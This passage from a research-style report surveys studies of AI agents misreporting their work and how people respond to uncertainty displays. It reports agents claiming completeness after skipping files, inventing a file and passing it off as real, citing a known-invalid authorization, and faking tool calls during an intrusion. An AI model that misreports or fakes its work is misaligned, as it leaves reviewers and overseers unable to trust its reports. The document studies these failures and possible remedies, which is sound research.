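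Delegation can also introduce false reports, because the main agent often has only the subagent's own account of what it read. Anthropic acknowledges, in a document quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

### How far the rates apply

Smyth and colleagues chose large folders with scattered evidence for their tasks partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce overclaiming, so overclaiming rates will probably be lower for short, easy work. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. Five tasks is a small sample, even with repeated runs of each. The researchers also can't rule out that limits on how much text the open-weight models can hold affected those models' results.

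A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. The researchers used neutral prompts to reduce this risk. They argue that if models overclaim more when they detect no monitoring, the measured rates are too low.

### Newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) found a similar difference between the two companies' agents. Its test asks an agent to find every document of some kind in a collection of thousands, such as every medical paper that reports a certain drug reaction. The researchers ran each agent 100 times and examined the final message from each run.

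| Model | Relevant documents found | Said the results might be incomplete | Mentioned only a limit of the method | Mentioned neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 62.8% | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 69.6% | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 72 | 27 | 1 |

The OpenAI agents mostly read a sample of documents, used it to write search rules, and ran those rules over the whole collection. On the medical papers, they saw most of the text of only about one paper in a thousand. They missed about a quarter of the relevant papers, but none of their 20 final messages for that task mentioned a possible gap. When an agent did mention a gap, it could be very precise. One reported that it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records.

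A search rule crudely examines each document, so using one is not quite the same as leaving a file unopened. But a physician who needs every case should know that the model read only papers selected by keyword. The prompts told agents to write their answers to a file, whereas OverclaimBench also asked how they had scoped their review, which may explain some of the failures to disclose this. The difference between companies may come from the programs as well as the models, because the OpenAI models ran in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code.

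Claude Opus 5.5, the more candid model in this comparison, was also the more expensive. It had its subagents read much of the collections, and one pass through the ten tasks cost $317, compared with $36 for GPT-6.1-Sol. Adding a sentence about the unread documents would have added almost nothing to the cost of GPT-6.1-Sol's run.

### False completion claims in other work

A false completion claim is a statement that a task is finished when it isn't. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents work through long cases for patients. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. *CAVEAT* (2026) found that shopping agents often said they had searched enough, whether they had searched broadly or compared only a few products. In each of 50 failed runs on CAVEAT's hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages of results.

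Developers now measure such claims themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (technical reports) released with its Claude 5 models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it observed in coding work. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of misalignment episodes. That percentage doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report.

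Agents also leave parts of a single answer unchecked. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 215 questions whose answers must meet at least three separate conditions. After each search step, another model recorded whether the search results supported each condition and whether the agent treated it as met. The best agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but 52.1% of its answers had at least one condition that the search results contradicted or did not support. About a third of its correct answers had this flaw, which a test of the final answer alone would have missed.

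Ko and colleagues describe four ways an agent can leave unchecked or wrongly accepted claims in its answer. It may assert that a condition holds without evidence, overlook evidence against it, repeat searches that find nothing new, or stop without ever considering the condition. These failures don't necessarily involve a false report, because an agent can give an answer without saying what it verified.

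In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents report problems that make a task impossible. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools, missing documents or files that didn't contain the answer. On average, agents failed to disclose the problem in 62.5% of runs when the file-reading tools were broken, and in 76.4% when the file was readable but irrelevant. When asked to download a document that didn't exist, they invented a file and passed it off as the real one in 45% of runs.

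GPT-5 disclosed the problem every time the document didn't exist, but only 27.5% of the time when the document existed and the download tool was missing. The models tested are now old, and this test used failing tools, while the tools in OverclaimBench work. But a reviewer could encounter either problem in the memo. The agent might skip the supply contract because the folder is large, or fail to open it and guess the end date.

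### Why agents hide gaps

Researchers have tested only a few of the proposed causes. Guo and colleagues took three models that had often concealed failures and changed one part of the models' instructions at a time. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did not report the failure, before and after each change.

| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
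|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Remove the task that follows the download | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
| Remove hints about the file's content | 90.0% → 90.0% | 90.0% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70.0% |
| Forbid guessing and ask for problems to be reported | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |

The required answer format had a large effect on whether all three models disclosed failures. An agent that may answer only A, B, C or D has no obvious place to write that a file didn't open, so a developer who needs a fixed format should probably include a field for failures. A plain instruction to report problems helped about as much, but the models still didn't disclose between a quarter and a half of the failures.

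*DecepEval* (2026) found that agents deceived more often when they were given an inducement to do so than in neutral conditions, in all three kinds of task. In one run, an agent cited an authorization it knew to be invalid to gain an immediate benefit. Such inducements can't explain the results of OverclaimBench, whose prompts offered none.

Another possible cause is that agents lose track of what they have verified. Ko and colleagues tested this by showing agents an updated list of supported and unsupported conditions after each step. For an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the share of insufficiently verified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the share fell only from 52.1% to 51.4%. Losing track therefore explains part of the problem in some agents but very little in others.

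The explanation that Smyth and colleagues discuss most is that training may have rewarded false claims of completeness. A grader often sees a convincing final report but can't tell whether the agent did the work. If it gives a higher score to a report that claims completeness than to one that admits a gap, training will favor the false claim. A related possibility is that the training tasks were so easy that agents always finished them. Claiming completion and achieving it would then have earned the same reward, and the difference would appear only when the work became long or tedious. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, so both are still conjecture.

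Some indirect evidence supports the first account. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. When it trained GPT-5, it included impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. The training may still have served its original purpose, since admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting to having skipped a possible one.

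Guo and colleagues also conjecture that training for helpful conversation may favor a fluent, finished answer, and that a short message such as "file not found" may be too weak a signal to stop the agent.

### Training models to report honestly

One remedy is to train the model to tell the truth about itself when asked. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) call their version self-report fine-tuning in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one where the model answers correctly and one where it answers incorrectly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers.

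They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret objective. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, even though this cost far more, and it was instructed not to reveal this. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The retrained model admitted having one almost every time, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs where it had no secret objective. When asked open-ended questions, it disclosed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

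Surprisingly, training GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes about school subjects carried over to admitting secret instructions. This worked only when the training also taught the model to give the false answers it then admitted. Training on the honest replies alone had almost no effect on the later tests, because GPT-4.1 already admitted its mistakes in such short conversations.

Results from the two largest developers fit this condition. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on honest self-reports in situations where the models would otherwise have lied. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar tests, three of which used models deliberately trained to lie. The team also tried reserving part of the output for honest statements, but this worked no better than training the model to be honest in general and then asking it for an honest statement.

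Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write a separate confession after its main answer, and rewarded the confession only for its accuracy. Confessions improved somewhat, but they had been fairly good before the training. A review of the errors found no deliberate omissions before or after training, so the training may have made confessions more thorough rather than more honest. That distinction matters for research on deception, but thoroughness is also useful to a reviewer who needs a list of unchecked claims.

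None of these experiments asked a model which files it had left unread or which tests it had skipped. Li and colleagues also corrected a different honesty problem, in which the model had been explicitly instructed to keep its objective secret. Agents in OverclaimBench received no such instruction, and nobody questioned them afterwards. A direct question such as "Which files did you not open?" might therefore produce many more admissions even without new training, but this is untested.

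An honest model also can't report information it doesn't have. A main agent that accepts a subagent's false report will pass it on in good faith. If an agent opened the contract but misread the end date, it will honestly report that it checked the date.

### Building the list from the log

Software can also compile the list of unchecked material from the log. A simple version could use the OverclaimBench program that measures coverage by counting touched files. Below every agent's report, it would print "59 of 100 files never opened" and list those files, whatever the agent claims. This would have exposed every omission and explicit overclaim in the benchmark, because those labels depend on the coverage measure.

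A reviewer needs to know which files each claim depends on, and a list of files alone doesn't show this. For example, the memo's contract date might come from one unopened document among 59. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that tries to connect claims to their sources. It runs alongside an agent and copies the agent's messages, commands and results into a fixed record. Another model then groups the steps and links them to files, tests and conclusions, using link types such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can follow these links from a claim in the final report back to the evidence and open the original record.

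In one of the two examples that Kim and colleagues describe, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library. After the first version passed the tests, the agent looked at how the library handles missing points on a route, added a safeguard and wrote a test for it. The final report mentioned one successful test run, but the links showed which test had covered which part of the function. This is close to what a reviewer needs, because knowing that the tests passed is of little use without knowing what they tested.

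The system does not yet produce a list of unchecked claims, but a developer could build one by selecting every claim without a "supports" or "checked by" link. Kim and colleagues list highlighting unsupported claims as future work. A model generates the links and can make mistakes, so the list could include claims that the agent did check, where a link is missing, or omit unchecked claims that have a false link. The two examples show that the method can work, but the researchers did not measure how often the links are right or whether they help reviewers find more errors.

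A program can also check a completion claim against the work itself. In *StructAgent* (2026), an agent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. When it declared the task done after eight, a separate auditing step inspected the cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 were present. This works well when the requirement is as clear as a filled cell, but the auditing step would need a source to check that each city is correct.

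Most of what a log can't show happens after the agent has opened the right source. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report 17% of the defects for which they had seen all the necessary lines. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof, it sometimes restated the flawed step in its correct form and then approved the proof. They suspect the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written. The log would show only that the model had opened the file and read every line.

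A test record can mislead in the same way. Zhang and colleagues had agents search for faulty programs, and GPT-6.1-Sol ran the programs on the sample cases supplied with each problem. Of 305 faulty programs, 221 passed every sample case and failed only on hidden tests. The agent missed 197 of those 221, and the log contained a genuine test result for each one.

The record also has to be complete, and the agent must not be able to alter it. Kim and colleagues warn that the signals their system receives during a run may not cover every tool, so they also keep the full transcript. Deliberate tampering is a more serious risk. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A list of unchecked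 claims built from those transcripts would have counted the faked steps as completed.

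## Experiments that compare overall scores with located doubts

Even an honest and complete list of unchecked claims helps only if reviewers act on it, and a developer has reason to prefer it to a single score only if reviewers make better use of it. Several experiments come close to testing whether they do, by showing people located doubts. These are marks or sentences that tie uncertainty to one part of an answer, such as a reasoning step, a phrase or a quotation. A located doubt expressed in words is called a named doubt.

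### Thinking about particular unknowns

The psychological case for pointing out specific gaps in knowledge predates chatbots. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) argues that people are often overconfident because they weigh the evidence they have and forget the evidence they lack. In one experiment, 254 students answered eight four-option general-knowledge questions and estimated how likely they were to be right. Before estimating, one group wrote down two things they didn't know that would have helped. For a question about car engines, this might be "I don't know what a CX-5 is". Another group used an older technique, writing two reasons why an option they had rejected might be correct.

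| Before giving their confidence, participants | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrote nothing | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| listed two unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| argued for a rejected option | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |

Listing unknowns removed about a third of the overconfidence. The small rise in accuracy could be due to chance, and it didn't reappear in the next experiment, where participants got 62.3% of questions right without listing unknowns and 62.0% when they listed them. Overconfidence in that experiment fell from 5.5 points to 0.8. Most of the change came on topics where people had been overconfident, such as the calories in food, where overconfidence fell from 15.3 points to 6.8. It hardly changed on the other topics, though the difference between the two kinds of topic narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063).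 If the effect is this selective, listing unknowns would help reviewers avoid the underreliance that general hedging can cause.

These participants thought of the unknowns themselves, whereas a reviewer would get them from an AI system. Walters and colleagues suspect that telling people what they are missing may persuade them less than a concrete argument for another answer. But people prompted to list unknowns can list only the gaps they recognize. Someone who doesn't know that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium won't list missing information about uranium. An AI system could point out that gap to a reviewer who would have missed it.

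Walters and colleagues also say it is unclear whether specific unknowns, such as whether an injured quarterback will play, work better than general ones, such as how two teams match up. Their results support asking what is missing but don't show that a specific gap has more effect than a general one.

### One medical answer with three kinds of uncertainty

In the medical study mentioned earlier, Villavicencio and colleagues compared an overall score with finer marks directly. They divided their 192 participants, mostly college graduates and none in medical jobs, into four groups of 48. Everyone read the same eight answers to yes-or-no questions, written by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The groups differed in what they saw besides the text:

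- The control group saw no uncertainty.
- The score group saw a bar with one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer.
- The step group saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each.
- The word group saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities, with darker red for less probable words. They could also set a threshold so that only the most uncertain words stayed red.

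| Group | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. Since the AI was right on half of the questions, a participant's expected accuracy is

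accuracy = 50% + ½ × (agreement with right answers − agreement with wrong answers).

A warning can therefore raise accuracy only by widening the gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones. Word shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, a statistically significant increase, but agreement with right answers and with wrong answers both rose by nearly six points. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassures people about particular parts of the text. When most words are unmarked, those words may look safe, even though token probabilities partly reflect word choice rather than correctness.

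The score group agreed with wrong answers about as often as the control group did, which is harder to explain because the overall score was quite informative on these questions. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 42%, 55%, 75% and 87%, and three of the four right ones had 7%, 21% and 52%. In 11 of the 12 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty, which is an AUROC of 0.92. Anyone who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have got five of those seven questions right.

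In their comments, some participants said they did not understand where the percentage came from, and others had noticed that it didn't always match the quality of the answer. One person treated a score of around 50% as a reason to look for facts, so the score did prompt some checking. The score group said they had used a web search for 51.2% of the wrong answers and 39.7% of the right ones. But searching didn't necessarily settle a question this hard. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half of the answers right.

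Participants' confidence in their own answers fell significantly in the score and step groups. A rating of 4.25 out of 5 looks high for people who got a third of the questions wrong, so the drop was probably in the right direction. As in the experiments on listing unknowns, their answers did not improve.

### Less checking after detailed doubts

The step group checked less than the control group. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the control group, and searched the web on 24.7%, against 34.2%. They also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI (74.3% against 67.5%). When participants later explained their choices, twelve in the step group gave reasons for not verifying, compared with five in the score group and four in the word group.

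The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain because Villavicencio and colleagues report conflicting figures. They give the step group's overall click rate as 31.8%, but the separate rates are 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which can't average to 31.8%. All three rates are well below the control group's, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Villavicencio and colleagues think the step group treated the diagram as a kind of internal check and used it instead of outside sources. This would be a serious side effect for the memo's reviewer, who might see a detailed display of doubts, feel that the checking had already been done, and not check the contract date.

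On a more favorable reading of the search logs, the step group may have cut mainly the searches it didn't need. It searched the web on 33.9% of the questions where the AI was wrong, almost the same as the control group's overall rate, but on only 15.7% of those where the AI was right. The control group's search rate did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question. The step group's accuracy fits this reading, since it was only about one percentage point lower than the control group's, or about four answers in 384.

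However, accuracy is a weak test of the harm from skipped checks, because checking did not help much in this study. Some of the links were broken or irrelevant, and one error could be spotted from the list of sources without opening any of them. The AI stated that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug spironolactone for acne, but one of the listed sources was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Reviewers with good sources could lose more accuracy by not checking them.

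### A certainty figure with and without reasons

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked in *Show me the evidence* whether reasons for uncertainty help people who already have a confidence score. The same four researchers had created CLUE, the method described earlier for explaining a model's uncertainty. In the new experiment, 208 people each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave a verdict of true or false with a certainty percentage. Participants had five minutes per claim and could use the verdict or do more research.

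One group saw only the verdict and the number. Another also read an explanation of the verdict, and the third read a CLUE explanation of the model's uncertainty, which the researchers had lightly edited. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict by clicking boxes on the same screen.

| What participants saw | Used right advice | Used wrong advice | Participants who opened both documents for every claim |
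|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty number alone | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Number and explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Number and explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People who read about the model's uncertainty used both right and wrong advice slightly less than people who saw the number alone, but these differences were not statistically significant. The gap between the use of right and wrong advice was 39 points with the uncertainty explanation and 37 points with the number alone, so the explanation hardly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

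The fall in document opening was much clearer, but the doubts alone can't explain it, because it was just as large among people who read an explanation of the verdict that didn't mention the model's uncertainty. Participants seem to have used any detailed text as a substitute for reading some of the documents. Both kinds of explanation quoted the documents, so participants had already seen the passages the AI had picked out as most important. Those passages may have been enough when they were quoted fairly. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation with selective quotations could be very persuasive, and that people would find the selectiveness harder to notice with longer documents.

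Reading less did not measurably increase the use of wrong advice here. The documents were short excerpts, and some errors were easy to spot. For example, the AI endorsed with 73% certainty the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. A person could reject that verdict after opening only the first document, which says that some tea bags do not.

The researchers put the certainty number at a disadvantage by choosing claims for which it did not distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Four of the eight verdicts had certainty above 50% and four had certainty below 50%, and half of each set were right. People still followed the number, using 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones across all groups. The difference was 21 points with the number alone and 12 with the uncertainty explanation. Reading the explanation may have made people rely less on an uninformative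 number, but this change was not statistically significant either.

The explanations also varied in quality. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The AI correctly judged this false, with 31% certainty. The explanation of the verdict quoted evidence that a well-placed windmill can generate that much energy within three years. One of the three points in the uncertainty explanation was that the AI was less certain because the phrase "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim. That would be little help to somebody deciding whether to do more research. Participants had mixed opinions of the explanations, and one called some of them contradictory and confused.

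The wording of the question matters too. In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, and they mostly read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then asked whether they would use the AI's verdict, which made people consider it. However, participants faced no penalty for choosing more research instead. In real work, more research takes time, so a reviewer who rejected more than a quarter of correct advice, as these participants did, would lose time.

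### Ratings of highlighted text and code

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) studied designs that color parts of an answer according to how well they agree with a source. Each of its two experiments had 104 participants, all IBM employees. In the first, participants saw an answer about Beyoncé's film roles that was about half wrong, next to a source text that the researchers told them to trust. The second used one medical question and one personnel question.

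Participants rated six designs and a plain version of the answer. Two designs colored everything, from red for contradicted text to green for supported text. Two colored only the passages with low scores, and two added a number to every passage. Each design came in a version for phrases and a version for single terms.

The designs that colored only weak passages are the closest to a list of named doubts, but people preferred everything colored. In the second experiment, participants ranked all seven versions from best to worst. Full coloring by phrase had an average rank of 2.56, compared with 3.62 for coloring only weak phrases and 5.14 for plain text. Perhaps people liked the green because it showed which passages the system had found to match the source. When only weak passages are colored, an unmarked phrase could be verified or never checked.

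Participants' ratings give weaker evidence that highlighting makes checking easier. In the first experiment, they rated it easier to judge the answer's accuracy with full coloring by phrase than with plain text (4.74 against 4.29 on a seven-point scale). In the second, the ratings were 5.03 and 4.81, a difference that could be due to chance. Numbers on single words made the task seem harder (3.57). Answers in the second experiment had more marked terms, which may have cluttered the text.

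Trust rose with all six designs in the first experiment, from 2.63 with plain text to between 3.21 and 3.62, even though half of the answer was wrong. The increase came from the 87 people who had rated the plain answer as inaccurate. The other 17 trusted the system less once they saw the errors marked. Do and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. The ratings may also reflect trust in the system that marked the errors more than trust in the one that made them, and a reviewer needs to keep these judgments separate.

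These ratings can't show whether anyone would find more errors or make better decisions. The researchers made the scores themselves or calculated them from a known correct answer, so the marks were more reliable than those of most real systems. Everyone saw the plain version first, which makes comparisons with it less certain. None of the designs gave one score for the whole answer.

Do and colleagues left out an overall score because of earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues on AI-written code. In their summary of that work, programmers reacted badly to a score for a whole piece of code, which they found hard to interpret and unhelpful for locating errors, while highlighting uncertain tokens helped them make more focused edits and left them more satisfied. Highlighting suits code because programmers have to edit particular lines and seldom accept or reject a whole program, but its value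 depends on whether the uncertain tokens are the faulty ones. Do and colleagues also mention a 2020 analysis of code translation in which Agarwal and colleagues found no correlation between a model's confidence scores and actual programming errors.

Highlights can also make an answer look better supported than it is. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlights the facts its answer depends on, and the paper warns that these highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers. As a possible remedy, a second model rates its confidence in each highlight. The second model gave a low rating to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. Low ratings were only about twice as common in wrong answers, so a low rating would be a modest reason for doubt. The test used stored answers, so it doesn't show how people would respond to the ratings.

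### Underlined quotations in climate scripts

*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), studied doubts that came from comparing an AI assistant's answers with their sources. Twenty-six writers, journalists, filmmakers and other professionals used the assistant to develop climate stories from 162 research documents, which it quoted in its answers. Each participant worked for 20 minutes with a basic version that had numbered citations and 20 minutes with a version that also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red.

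The software searched the source for the quotation and chose green for a close match, yellow for a partial match and red for a match of only a few words. Clicking the quotation opened the source at the right place. A red underline therefore means roughly "I could not find this sentence in the document", which a reviewer can act on without knowing anything about the model's confidence.

Most of these doubts were correct. Of 1,340 quotations, the software marked 84 as yellow or red. The researchers checked all 84 by hand and found that 79 were faulty. The AI had invented 37 of them, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The other five of the 84 flags, or 6%, were false alarms, a far smaller share than in the earlier calculation for signals from inside the model. But the method works only for claims that the system can look up word for word. The researchers did not report a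 similar check of the green quotations, so the number of missed errors is unknown. A real quotation can also mislead if the AI uses it out of context.

| Average per participant | Basic version | Version with underlines |
|---|---|---|
| Times the pointer rested on a citation or underlined quotation | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Sources opened | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Sources opened for less than 30 seconds | 0.3 | 1.3 |
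| Trust in the system (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.1 |

The first row makes the underlines look more effective than they were. Of the 555 times participants rested the pointer on something in the underlined version, 525 were on the underlined quotations, and the basic version had no underlines. Pointing at the numbered citations fell from about 90 times in the basic version to 30 in the underlined one. The increase in sources opened could be due to chance (p = 0.26), but the increase in short visits was statistically significant.

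There is better evidence that the colors guided attention. The 18 people who pointed at both doubtful and well-matched quotations pointed an average of 3.2 times at each doubtful quotation and 0.9 times at each well-matched one. But people can point at a quotation without checking it, and Xu and colleagues did not report how many faulty quotations ended up in the scripts.

The underlined version also differed by letting people jump straight to the quoted passage and by including a three-dimensional map of the documents, although only six people clicked on the map. The jump made visits quick, so short visits might have increased even without the colors. No version gave a single score for the whole answer, so the study compares located doubts with no doubts.

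### What these designs can show

Only Villavicencio and colleagues compared an overall score with located doubts and measured people's decisions, and their located doubts were mostly numbers too. The step group got several percentages instead of one, and the word group got a percentage for each word. Nobody read a statement such as "I did not look up the approval dates", so the study compared coarse numbers with fine ones more than scores with statements.

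Both the method of estimating uncertainty and the display changed with the level of detail. The model stated its own uncertainty for whole answers and steps, while the word shading came from token probabilities. The displays were a bar, a diagram and colored text. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail calls for its own method in practice, and that using one method for all three would have put some at a disadvantage. This makes sense for a developer choosing between existing displays. But if the step group checked less, the cause could have been the percentages, the diagram or the neat arrangement of arguments. A group with the same diagram and no percentages would have helped separate these explanations.

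Villavicencio and colleagues also didn't control how accurate the doubts were. They deliberately left the model's uncertainty unadjusted, to reflect what current systems produce, and didn't measure whether the red words or doubtful steps were the mistaken ones. In the puzzle game, whether doubts helped depended largely on where they were placed. A finding of no effect could therefore mean that people can't use located doubts or that these doubts were in the wrong places.

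Located doubts also had little chance to help in these tasks. Each medical question required one decision about one answer, and most of the text supported a single claim. One question was whether regulators approved the drug dupilumab for asthma before they approved it for chronic rhinosinusitis, an inflammation of the nose and sinuses. The AI wrongly answered no and spent two paragraphs explaining why regulators might have put rhinosinusitis first. Anyone who looked up the two approval dates could ignore that explanation, so doubts about its individual sentences added little to an overall uncertainty of 87%.

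Named doubts, by contrast, help the memo's reviewer better choose which claims to check. Participants in the medical study could open as many links and run as many searches as they wanted, and they never had to spread a few checks over many claims. Warren and colleagues set a time limit, but their participants also judged one claim at a time, with only two short documents to read.

All of these studies could easily have missed modest effects. Villavicencio and colleagues chose group sizes to detect a doubling of the odds, which for accuracy means a rise from about 66% to 79%. That is a lot to expect from a change in display. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise, a study like theirs would need about 170 people per group if each person's eight answers were independent, and about 410 with the correlation between answers that they assumed when planning. In the fact-checking study,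 the use of wrong advice would have had to differ by about eight points between two groups to be distinguishable from chance, and the largest difference was just over seven.

None of the studies described here tests a plain list of unchecked claims against a score alone. A small test would be enough if it used the kind of work where a list should help. Suppose reviewers receive memos like the one in the first section, each with ten claims, and have time to check two claims per memo. Some see "93%", and others see that the model did not check the contract date or the lawsuit. If the second group follows the list and the first picks claims at random, the second should find 0.60 errors per memo and the first 0.136. With 20 reviewers per group and eight memos each, that difference would be about eight times its standard error. It would still be easy to detect if reviewers followed the list only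 half the time.

The test should include reviewers who know the subject, and some reviewers should receive a list of doubts that omits the actual errors. The experiments so far have not shown whether people who receive a list also check anything that isn't on it.

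## Whether explanations or evidence help more than warnings

A reviewer who learns that the memo's contract date is doubtful still has to find the contract and read the clause. Some researchers therefore think AI systems should give people material for checking an answer instead of a statement of how certain the system is. Warren and colleagues mention one such proposal, Evaluative AI, in which a system gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one.

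Warnings can also make people use less of an AI's good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw highlights on uncertain words, and some got advice that left out the direct answer. These measures reduced overreliance, but they generally reduced use of good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to follow the advice, and only on the LSAT questions. Evidence might avoid this side effect, because a quoted contract clause supports the correct date even when the AI gives the wrong one.

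### Sending doubtful cases to people

The most detailed test of this idea is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users was accurate. Trained raters had already determined the correct label for each sentence.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select word-for-word quotations, explain what they showed and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence score was the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict, and it was fairly well calibrated.

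The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers without help were right on 75.1%, or 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote among several workers. The researchers then combined the two by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the workers' vote otherwise. This gave 89.3%, better than either alone. The rule sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The gain was therefore

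(280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points.

Confidence scores can be useful in this way even if no reviewer sees them. But sending cases to people helps only if they do better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low, which they didn't in the earlier experiment with census data. Jain and colleagues may also have slightly overestimated the gain here, because they chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured it.

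### Quotations with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work, each with a separate group of workers. The table gives results for the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What workers saw | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
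| The same, with the AI's explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is calculated from the others in its row. The paper also gives 69.3% for unaided workers in one place, but only 67.3% fits the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts.

The quotations improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. No other display clearly improved overall accuracy. The evidence for the quotations is only moderately strong (p = 0.023), since the study made nine such comparisons. Workers shown search results without selected quotations were 68.7% accurate, hardly better than with no help, so the AI's selection of quotations seems to have been what helped. Workers shown two opposing arguments were 64.9% accurate, perhaps because they had twice as much text to read.

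Jain and colleagues counted a display as causing overreliance if it made people less accurate than unaided workers when the AI was wrong. Every display that paired a verdict with either an explanation or a confidence score did so. With a verdict alone, the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. On the sentences the AI got wrong, its confidence scores were all 62% or lower, and the display described even 65% as "low". The verdict therefore misled people even when the score correctly warned them that it was doubtful. Offering to double workers' pay if they got at least 80% right didn't prevent overreliance on the verdict with an explanation either.

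The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held at other levels of AI accuracy, adding the explanation and verdict would lead to more accurate decisions than quotations alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, accepting every verdict would be more accurate than using either display, so the explanation would be the best choice only between about 74% and 76%.

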